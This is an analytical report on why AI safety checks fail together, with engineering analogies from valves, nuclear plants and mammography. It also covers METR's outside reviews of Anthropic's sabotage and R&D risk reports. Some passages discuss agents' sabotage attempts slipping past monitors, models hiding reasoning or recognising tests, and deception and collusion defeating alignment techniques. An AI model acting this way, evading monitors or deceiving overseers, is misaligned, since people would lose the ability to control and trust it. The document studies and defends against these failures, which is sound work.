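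Comparing models from the same company with models from different companies doesn't show how much training matters either. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. The study of numerical estimates found no clear family effect. These results might mean that training matters little, or that all the companies trained on much the same public text, in which case models from different companies could share nearly as many misconceptions as models from one.

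Some direct evidence links the overlap in models' errors to shared origin. In the larger of the two leaderboard data sets, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that differed in which questions they got right. The clusters matched the models' developers and families rather than subjects such as mathematics or reading, so the researchers concluded that question difficulty could not explain all the overlap.

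Checkers that work in different ways are more informative, because they face the same cases without the same training. Kohli estimated that ten human labellers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same inference items, about twice as many as the nine models. This slightly overstates the human figure, since the correct answer was whatever most of the labellers had said. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that, for checks on the actions of AI agents, two AI judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while a fixed set of rules plus one judge was worth about two. This suggests that the hard cases were not equally hard for every kind of checker, since the rules would otherwise have failed alongside a judge about as often as another judge did.

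## Ways to reduce the failures that checks share

Two checks fail together when one cause can reach both. Engineering lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever the checks share that exposes both to that cause. If a misconception in public text misleads two AI monitors, the misconception is the root cause, and the training text the monitors share is the coupling factor. Removing a root cause prevents both single and joint failures, while removing a coupling factor stops one cause from making both checks fail but leaves each check as likely to fail as before.

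### The beta factor

Process engineers summarise all the couplings in one number. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that strike all the channels at once. Suppose that a gas plant has two identical shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow, and that a failed valve goes unnoticed until the next routine test. If each valve fails at rate λ and the tests are a time τ apart, the average chance that neither valve works when needed is about

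[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

The squared term covers two separate failures, and the rest covers failures with a common cause. The divisors come from averaging over the time between tests.

If λτ is 0.02, a single valve fails on one demand in 100. If the valves shared no causes of failure, the pair would fail about once in 7,500 demands. With a β of 5%, the pair fails about once in 1,600 demands, and with 12%, about once in 770. At 12%, common causes account for 92% of the risk. Adding a third identical valve would lower the risk by only 8%, because in this model a common cause disables every valve. Halving β to 6% would lower it by 45%.

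Engineers often get β from a checklist. The one in the safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training. It gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for the logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that nobody explains the scores, and that fixing one or two problems doesn't change the result.

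Field data suggest that the usual figures for β are too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests a β of 12% for shutdown valves and 20% for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had 5% for both, and 15% for gas detectors, where the handbook had 7%. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had a great many, so even a good average may be badly wrong for a particular plant.

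### Different methods

Checks that work by different methods are the least likely to be wrong for the same reason. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a tool which detects memory errors does not share a language model's assumptions about what safe code looks like. Such a tool's weakness is coverage, because it finds only the kinds of fault that its makers designed it to find. Each method costs something different and leaves different gaps:

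- Proof covers inputs that nobody tested, and testing can expose a false assumption behind a proof, so a team that can afford both should use both.
- Fixed rules are cheap and fast, and no clever argument can talk them out of a decision. They miss whatever nobody wrote a rule for, and broad rules block many harmless actions.
- Human reviewers can notice that the requirement itself is wrong. They are slow and expensive, and they lose concentration when a system is nearly always right.
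- Learned models can read everything and may recognise a danger that nobody foresaw, but they may share misconceptions with one another and with the model they are checking.

### Different models, people and tools

Buying a reviewer from another AI company is easier than developing a new method, but it helps less. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They compared the improvement from a majority vote of three programs with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Trios from a single model achieved 27% of the expected improvement, and trios from more than one model achieved 44%. Mixing languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, while mixing prompts raised it only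 from 41% to 44%. A developer who gives one model three different instructions therefore gains little over using a single reviewer.

Programs that seem to fail differently can still have the same fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's contents were arranged.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found a correlation between errors of 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Using different families instead of repeating one model therefore removed less than a third of the correlation. Ghanem explains that a different company name is weak evidence of independence because two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially separate and still license the same model. A safety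 team should therefore ask suppliers which base model, training data and test tools they use, although suppliers may refuse to say.

People can also share training, as the 27 student programmers did. Reviewers from another profession may bring different habits, but they need longer to learn the system. Separate test tools take time to build and protect only against errors in the tools.

### Different evidence and equipment

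Two reviewers who read the same transcript will both miss whatever it leaves out. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by having separate shutdown systems respond to different physical quantities, such as pressure and neutron flux, so that one misleading measurement cannot make both fail. Similarly, one AI monitor could read an agent's transcript while another examined network traffic recorded by a separate machine. The traffic might show a connection that was missing from the transcript. Collecting and storing the extra evidence costs money, and both monitors would still miss a harm that left no trace in either record.

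Checks can also share power, servers or staff. UCS's *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* describes how boiling water reactors use steam turbines to drive some of the backup cooling pumps, so an electrical failure need not stop them all. Two AI monitors can fail together if they run on one server or if the same administrator account can switch both off. Using separate servers and accounts prevents this, but two copies of the same program still contain the same bugs. Using different equipment also complicates maintenance, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it partly because technicians may make more mistakes.

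### Reviewers who do not see each other's answers

A second reviewer who knows the first one's verdict may repeat it. Breast screening provides unusually good data on this because in many countries two people read every mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed about 75% of the time if the first verdict was visible and 70% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not the verdict was hidden.

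In this study, readers copied alarms but apparently not misses, the errors a safety team most wants to prevent. Hiding the verdict had no clear effect on the number of cancers found, though differences between screening centres may have affected the results. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which programmes that hid verdicts found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% in those that did not, but doctors also took more biopsies from women without cancer.

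*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish cases and found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues who were more experienced than themselves. It found no measurable effect of agreement on cancer detection, but could not rule one out.

Hiding verdicts is still worth trying because it is so easy to do. Ghanem recommends that people who check an AI's work record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The main drawback is that someone has to settle more disagreements. In the English data, the readers disagreed about 39% of the first reader's recalls when the verdict was hidden and 33% when it was visible. Hiding verdicts also doesn't help when a tumour is hard for every reader to see.

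### How the US nuclear regulator judges diversity

In 2010 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, also known as NUREG/CR-7007, to answer the question "how much diversity is enough?" Earlier guidance listed so many possible differences that plant owners struggled to apply it. Their analyses typically fell back on using different people, because that was the option least likely to cause trouble with the regulator. The 2010 report sorts differences into seven categories:

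| Category | Example of a difference between two safety systems |
|---|---|
| Design | One uses analogue circuits and the other is digital |
| Equipment manufacturer | Different companies make them to different designs |
| Logic-processing equipment | They use different kinds of processor |
| Function | They stop the reactor by different means |
| Life cycle | Different organisations design them |
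| Logic | They use different algorithms |
| Signal | They respond to different physical quantities |

The report then combines these into three baseline strategies. Strategy A uses fundamentally different technologies, such as the computerised main system and analogue backup at Sizewell B. Strategy B uses distinct approaches within one technology. At Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, for example, one digital system runs on ordinary processors and the other on programmable logic chips. Strategy C uses variations of one approach, such as two makes of processor. All three include different design organisations, functions and signals. Under Strategy A, the different technologies automatically lead to different algorithms, but under B and C the engineers have to choose different algorithms deliberately.

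A reviewer works through six steps:

1. Identify the technologies.
2. Confirm that nothing has cancelled the differences they normally bring.
3. List the differences that the engineers added on purpose.
4. Match the combination to a baseline, an accepted variant or an alternative.
5. Compare it with the baselines.
6. Decide whether it is adequate.

The report acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify the effect of these differences or prove that they make failures independent. Its baselines come from expert judgement and from what existing plants and other industries have done. NRC staff have said that the agency's own review guidance on common-cause failure, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), refers to the report. Relying on precedent is reasonable for an industry with decades of operating experience. AI developers could borrow the categories, but they have no comparable record for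 judging which combinations are enough.

### Different assumptions about what could go wrong

Checks that use different methods and evidence can still work from the same list of dangers, so they can all miss a danger that isn't on it. Aviation engineers reduce this risk by searching for dangers in several ways. They trace the effects of each component's failure, look for equipment that one local accident could damage together, and consider outside events such as fire. An AI developer could similarly have one team start from a model's capabilities, another from past incidents and a third from an imagined catastrophe. This takes more staff time and won't catch dangers that none of the teams thinks of.

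Dung and Mai offer a way to plan around such assumptions. They list conditions in which a safety technique might fail, then mark which techniques each condition could defeat. They applied this to seven techniques for aligning AI, meaning for getting it to behave as people intend:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
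- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor.
- In AI debate, two models argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger AI.

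In the table, "yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail. "Cost" means that developers can't or won't spend the money or give up the performance that the technique requires. "Jumps" means extreme or sudden gains in capability, and "deception" means that models start pretending to be aligned early in their development. "Collusion" means that AI systems collude with each other. "Spillover" means that narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. "Hard to judge" means that evaluating work is not much easier than doing it, and "generalisation" means that a model behaves dangerously in situations unlike those in its alignment training.

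| Technique | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Hard to judge | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
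| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Dangerous generalisation could defeat six of the seven techniques. Jumps, deception, spillover and difficulty of judging could each defeat four. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical ratings, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, so using all three would add little protection against these conditions. Scientist AI differs from RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation in every column, but its cost makes companies unlikely to adopt it. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the problem of generalisation. They knew of no highly capable general system that had used debate.

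The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory. The table conflicts with their text, where they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. The ratings don't show how likely each condition is, and two techniques could fail together for a reason not on the list. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so a team planning independent checks would have to make its own table. The table would still be useful, because a column full of "yes" would show the team what kind of check it lacks.

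### Choosing a third check

A safety team could turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. List what the existing checks share, including training data, base model, tools, evidence, staff, servers and specification.
2. Find candidate checks that lack the most worrying of these.
3. Run the existing checks and the candidates on the same known dangers and the same harmless cases. Count how many of the dangers that every existing check missed each candidate catches, and how many more harmless cases it blocks.
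4. Claim only the measured gain in the safety case, and measure again whenever a model or tool changes.

Hospitals already measure what second readers add. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 Dutch screenings and second readers found another 82. The second readers recalled 612 more women, 530 of whom did not have cancer.

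In an invented example, a team has two AI reviewers from different companies and 1,000 recorded sabotage attempts by AI agents. Each reviewer misses 200. If their misses have a correlation of 0.47, as Liu found between model families, both miss about 115 attempts, compared with 40 if the misses were independent. If any one check can block an action, a third check can help only by catching some of those 115.

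The team considers a third AI reviewer, which is as good as the first two and as similar to them as they are to each other. Under Liu's model of shared difficulty, it would catch about 33 of the 115. The alternative is a set of fixed rules, such as a ban on sending files to unknown addresses. Suppose the rules miss half of all attempts but catch 52 of the 115.

| | Third AI reviewer | Fixed rules |
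|---|---|---|
| Attempts missed when used alone, out of 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Attempts caught, out of the 115 that both existing reviewers miss | 33 | 52 |
| Attempts that get past all three checks, out of 1,000 | 82 | 63 |
| Extra harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 60 | 200 |

Although the rules are much worse alone, they are better in combination. The measured number of attempts that get past all three checks is 63, whereas multiplying the three miss rates would give only 20. The team should therefore claim a miss rate of 6.3%, or, allowing for chance in the sample, no more than about 7.7% with 95% confidence.

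False alarms might still change the decision. If one action in 10,000 is sabotage, the rules stop about 3,800 harmless actions for each extra attempt they catch, while the AI reviewer stops about 1,800. A team without enough staff to handle that many false alarms could apply the rules only to irreversible actions and measure again.

The result depends on the quality of the test cases. Ghanem advises teams to include flaws that did not come from the model under test, keep the cases secret, and change them regularly, since an attacker who learned them could plan around them. A team that tries many candidates on the same 115 attempts should also test the best one on new attempts, because its high score may be partly luck.

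### Cost, quality and a shared specification

Diversity costs money that a team could spend on making one check better. The NRC's 2010 report found that the aerospace, aviation, chemical and rail industries used diversity less as a safeguard, partly because of size, weight, power and cost, and partly because they relied on high-quality work and accepted some risk. In the valve example, halving each valve's failure rate while β stayed at 12% would lower the risk by 52%, slightly more than halving β would. Improving quality is therefore a serious alternative to diversity wherever there is still room for improvement. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more when they are less certain or when failure would be worse. By that reasoning, there is a strong case for using diversity with AI models.

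A team that looks for different checks may also end up with bad ones. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 language models on three benchmarks. In every trio, at least one model was right on some question that the best model got wrong. But a majority vote beat the best model in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of trios, depending on the benchmark. One measure of diversity was almost perfectly correlated with the models' average inaccuracy, so choosing the models that scored highest on it would mostly mean choosing the worst ones.

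These results are a good reason to exclude weak checks from a vote, because two weak models can outvote a strong one that is right. The results matter less where any single check can block an action, because a weak check then cannot cancel a strong one's alarm. The drawback of adding a weak check there is the extra false alarms, which the team can measure.

The most serious objection is that all the checks may rely on the same mistaken specification. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an external specification, an AI reviewer from another model family can only compare code with code, not with what people wanted. Giving every reviewer the specification solves that problem, but then they all share its omissions. Ghanem argues that only the people responsible for a requirement can decide what it should say, and suggests planting known errors in requirements to see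 whether reviewers notice them.

If one danger in 50 falls outside the specification, and every check tests only for what the specification covers, adding checks can't bring the miss rate below 2%. The team's 1,000 test attempts wouldn't reveal these misses if they were based on the same specification.

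## What outside reviewers can conclude, and what their reviews have shown

A developer's checks usually start from its own list of dangers, but an outside reviewer can question the list itself. People disagree about what the reviewer should report publicly. Some want a certificate that a system has passed or failed. Others want an opinion with a grade showing how much the reviewer was able to see. Others think it is too early for either, at least for the worst risks from AI, and want reviewers to publish the evidence they find.

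### Pass or fail

A certificate suits people who have to act on a review but can't judge it themselves. A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know whether it may use the system, and a long opinion full of reservations leaves the hospital to guess. Certificates based on a public standard are also easy to compare, because two developers who hold the same one have met the same requirements. Because the reviewer can refuse to issue a certificate, the developer has a reason to fix problems before the review starts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say governments should write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. A purchasing officer could apply such a rule most easily if the audit result were a yes or no.

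Outside certification works well for narrow claims. A reviewer could certify that no computer in a developer's test laboratory had a route to the internet on a given day, since engineers know how to check that. There is no agreed test for a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low", so a certificate for it would present one reviewer's judgement as if it were a measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

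Certificates also go out of date because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true.

### An opinion graded by access

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of "frontier" developers, those whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Financial auditors already do something similar when they read a company's private accounts and publish a conclusion that investors can use. The AI auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels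 (AALs):

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
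| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The best argument for grading is that two reviewers can publish the same sentence and give readers very different grounds for trusting it. How much a favourable opinion is worth depends on how likely the reviewer was to object if something was wrong:

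odds of safety after the review = odds before × P(reviewer agrees | safe) / P(reviewer agrees | unsafe).

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a system is safe (odds of 9 to 1), and a reviewer agrees with 95% of sound safety claims. If deep access means the reviewer agrees with only 19% of unsound claims, a favourable review raises the reader's confidence to about 98% (45 to 1). If the reviewer has little access and would agree with 76% of unsound claims, the same review raises it only to about 92%.

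Nobody knows these percentages for any real reviewer, and a review's level doesn't provide them, but it does give readers a rough idea of which situation they are in. The level also lets reviewers state openly what they left out. Auditors who issue an AAL-1 report, for example, don't claim that they could have caught a company that was lying to them.

### Evidence without assurance

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Reviewers can't verify compliance with a standard that doesn't exist, and writing a good one requires knowing how large the risk of losing control of AI is now, what companies are doing about it, and whether that works. She therefore thinks reviewers should spend less time on companies' claims and more on their own investigations, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for inventive ways to test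 them. They should then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

She expects three benefits. Competing companies could copy each other's safety methods, which current publications don't describe in enough practical detail. Scientists outside the companies could join the argument about standards, and they would probably weigh safety against speed differently, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they have less to gain from going faster. And the public could judge whether reviewers were too friendly to the companies, because reviewers would have to show their reasoning.

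Her example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can.

The main objection is that some of the most useful evidence can't be published safely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read the evidence on the public's behalf because, they argue, many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. METR's approach of October 2026 tries to address this by letting a company remove confidential information from a METR report, while METR may tell readers that the company did so and whether any finding depends significantly on what is missing. Readers then at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

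### The Nimrod's independent adviser

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the British government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct in a bay near one of the tanks. Designers had created the danger over about twenty years by fitting and extending the ducts and then adding equipment for mid-air refuelling.

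Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems and a project team in the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case that the ministry had commissioned for the Nimrod. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and it did not disclose the scale of this at the meeting where it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ's representative at that meeting had not been properly briefed. QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

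Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. That assumption turned the safety case into paperwork confirming what everyone already believed. The Nimrod's good record was weak evidence about the risk of this fire, which needed a leak, a hot duct and a refuelling system that engineers fitted halfway through those years.

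QinetiQ was a separate company and could have read the reports, but independence and access were not enough because nobody made sure that it did the work. Its sign-off may even have done harm by giving the ministry a reason to stop looking. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, so that the people who rely on them would read them.

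### Boeing's employees as the regulator's reviewers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them, but Boeing pays and manages them. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

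A panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the people assessing it did not know this. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Unlike the Nimrod's adviser, the FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft, but it needed information to use that power, and much of that information came through Boeing employees.

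### METR's first review, October 2025

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, so outsiders can see how such reviews are done. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample test data, written answers and interviews with key staff. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of the assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

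Anthropic decided what to leave out of its public report and asked METR to comment publicly on those decisions. METR found them reasonable. One omission concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. That material mattered to METR's own conclusion, so METR recommended adding a summary of it, and Anthropic did. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers had to trust METR about those.

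The most important disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write down simple thoughts about bad goals, so it could behave badly with almost no deliberation and leave no signs that the tests would detect. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low.

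METR's review changed Anthropic's report before it was published. A draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, a few of them new. The changes improved the report, but readers could no longer see what the original had got wrong. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

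### Two reviews with the first draft on record

METR changed its practice in March 2026. It reviewed the original version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which it had received on 11 February, and then separately reviewed a revised version dated 3 March. METR recommended that people read the review of the original. Anthropic had again shared the unredacted text and other materials.

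METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody had that evidence when Anthropic decided to release the model.

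The May 2026 review, on the risk that the same model would automate research, was much more critical. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the flawed staff survey, though METR accepted the conclusion on other evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate AI research, but had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before that, which might also be dangerous. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning.

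For this review, METR received extra confidential material and reused some from an earlier review. It then wrote a second version to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The review led to corrections, but the summary of the second version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

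### October 2026: a veto that Anthropic did not use

The next review covered the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on models that might act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review fairly lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, the METR team made only minor changes and kept its conclusions.

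Anthropic's decision to allow the review is reassuring, but when a company can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows. Allowing one harmless review doesn't show whether the company would have allowed a damaging one. METR's statement that Anthropic made no redactions is therefore valuable, although Anthropic could have used its veto to block that statement too.

A reviewer who has only the report can still test the structure of its argument. In the August report, Anthropic claims that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence, two of which each make such misalignment "unlikely" and two of which each make it "somewhat unlikely". If all four share a blind spot, together they may add little to the strongest one. The claim matters a lot because Anthropic describes catastrophic harm from such misalignment,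 if it exists, as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reviewer would need the test data to find out whether the four lines of evidence do share a blind spot.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic's report also contains an assessment by Claude. That assessment may help find mistakes, but it isn't an outside review, since Anthropic made Claude and the report is partly about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

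### November 2026: much more access, and a disagreement

METR saw far more material for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

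Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. It therefore matters whether the speedup is just under or just over twofold.

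*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nothing in the public version was clearly false, but only someone who had read both versions could have noticed how much more certainty Anthropic expressed in the public one.

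In exchange for this access, METR accepted restrictions on what it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report that accompanied the review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

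So METR relied most on the evidence that outsiders could see least. Cotra's ideal is that readers can form their own view, but they could not do so for much of this assessment. The published part was still informative enough for Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, to conclude from it and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

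In the week METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. In an amended version of the filing, dated 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it didn't concede METR's point about the July models. Outsiders can't tell how much the review influenced the change.

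Greater access seems to explain the difference. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release using ordinary programmatic access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) summarised this evaluation on 9 November. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary contains METR's observations from September. For the broader picture, METR refers readers to the later assessment, for which it had seen much more.

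### What five agreements are worth

METR agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low. Those agreements alone can't show whether the risk was low each time, which is plausible for the earlier and weaker models, or whether METR saw too little to find out otherwise. METR's reservations, especially those of May and November, are more informative because a reviewer that approved everything would not have written them.

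Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the reviewer has read anything. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search for cybersecurity incidents had missed, and these led it to the fourth incident. An internal audit might have found them too, but the company had already searched once and believed it had finished.

These benefits are mostly corrections to reports and records. None of the five reviews ended with METR telling the public that a model was too dangerous, so nobody has seen how the arrangement would work in that case. METR can publish its opinion, and Anthropic decides what to do next.

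### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the writer SE Gyges argued that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. Some of METR's own statements support the first criticism. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with them influenced the process. METR offered companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer rules about what companies must disclose.

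METR deserves credit for this candour, which confirms that a reviewer can lose some independence without taking any money. If companies can leave silently, readers may hear only about those comfortable enough to stay.

Anthropic changed its terms the following month. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it can no longer veto METR's conclusions.

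The new terms address part of the criticism about independence, because Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over the October review, but they do less to address staffing. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, an automated first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six people each reading one a minute through every working day would need almost 13 years to read them all. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on samples and on AI tools, which may share blind spots with the models under review. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

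METR still has no authority beyond publishing its findings. Cotra would probably reply that authority should come later, because there are no agreed standards to enforce yet. That is reasonable for questions science hasn't settled, but less convincing for simple ones, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. A reviewer could answer that clearly today, and someone could act on the answer.

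Evaluators embedded in a company can watch a model being developed and talk to the people who build it, so they are much harder to mislead with a polished report. But after months in the same office, they may come to share their hosts' assumptions, which is the usual worry about "integrated" teams in engineering. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. Rotating the evaluators and having colleagues outside the company check their conclusions would probably help too.

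### Who pays

METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, while the consulting firm Accenture is working on different terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

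Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet. Accenture also has more Claude Code users than any other Anthropic customer, so it has a business interest in the reputation of the product it is evaluating. Anthropic's own October criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company under evaluation and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

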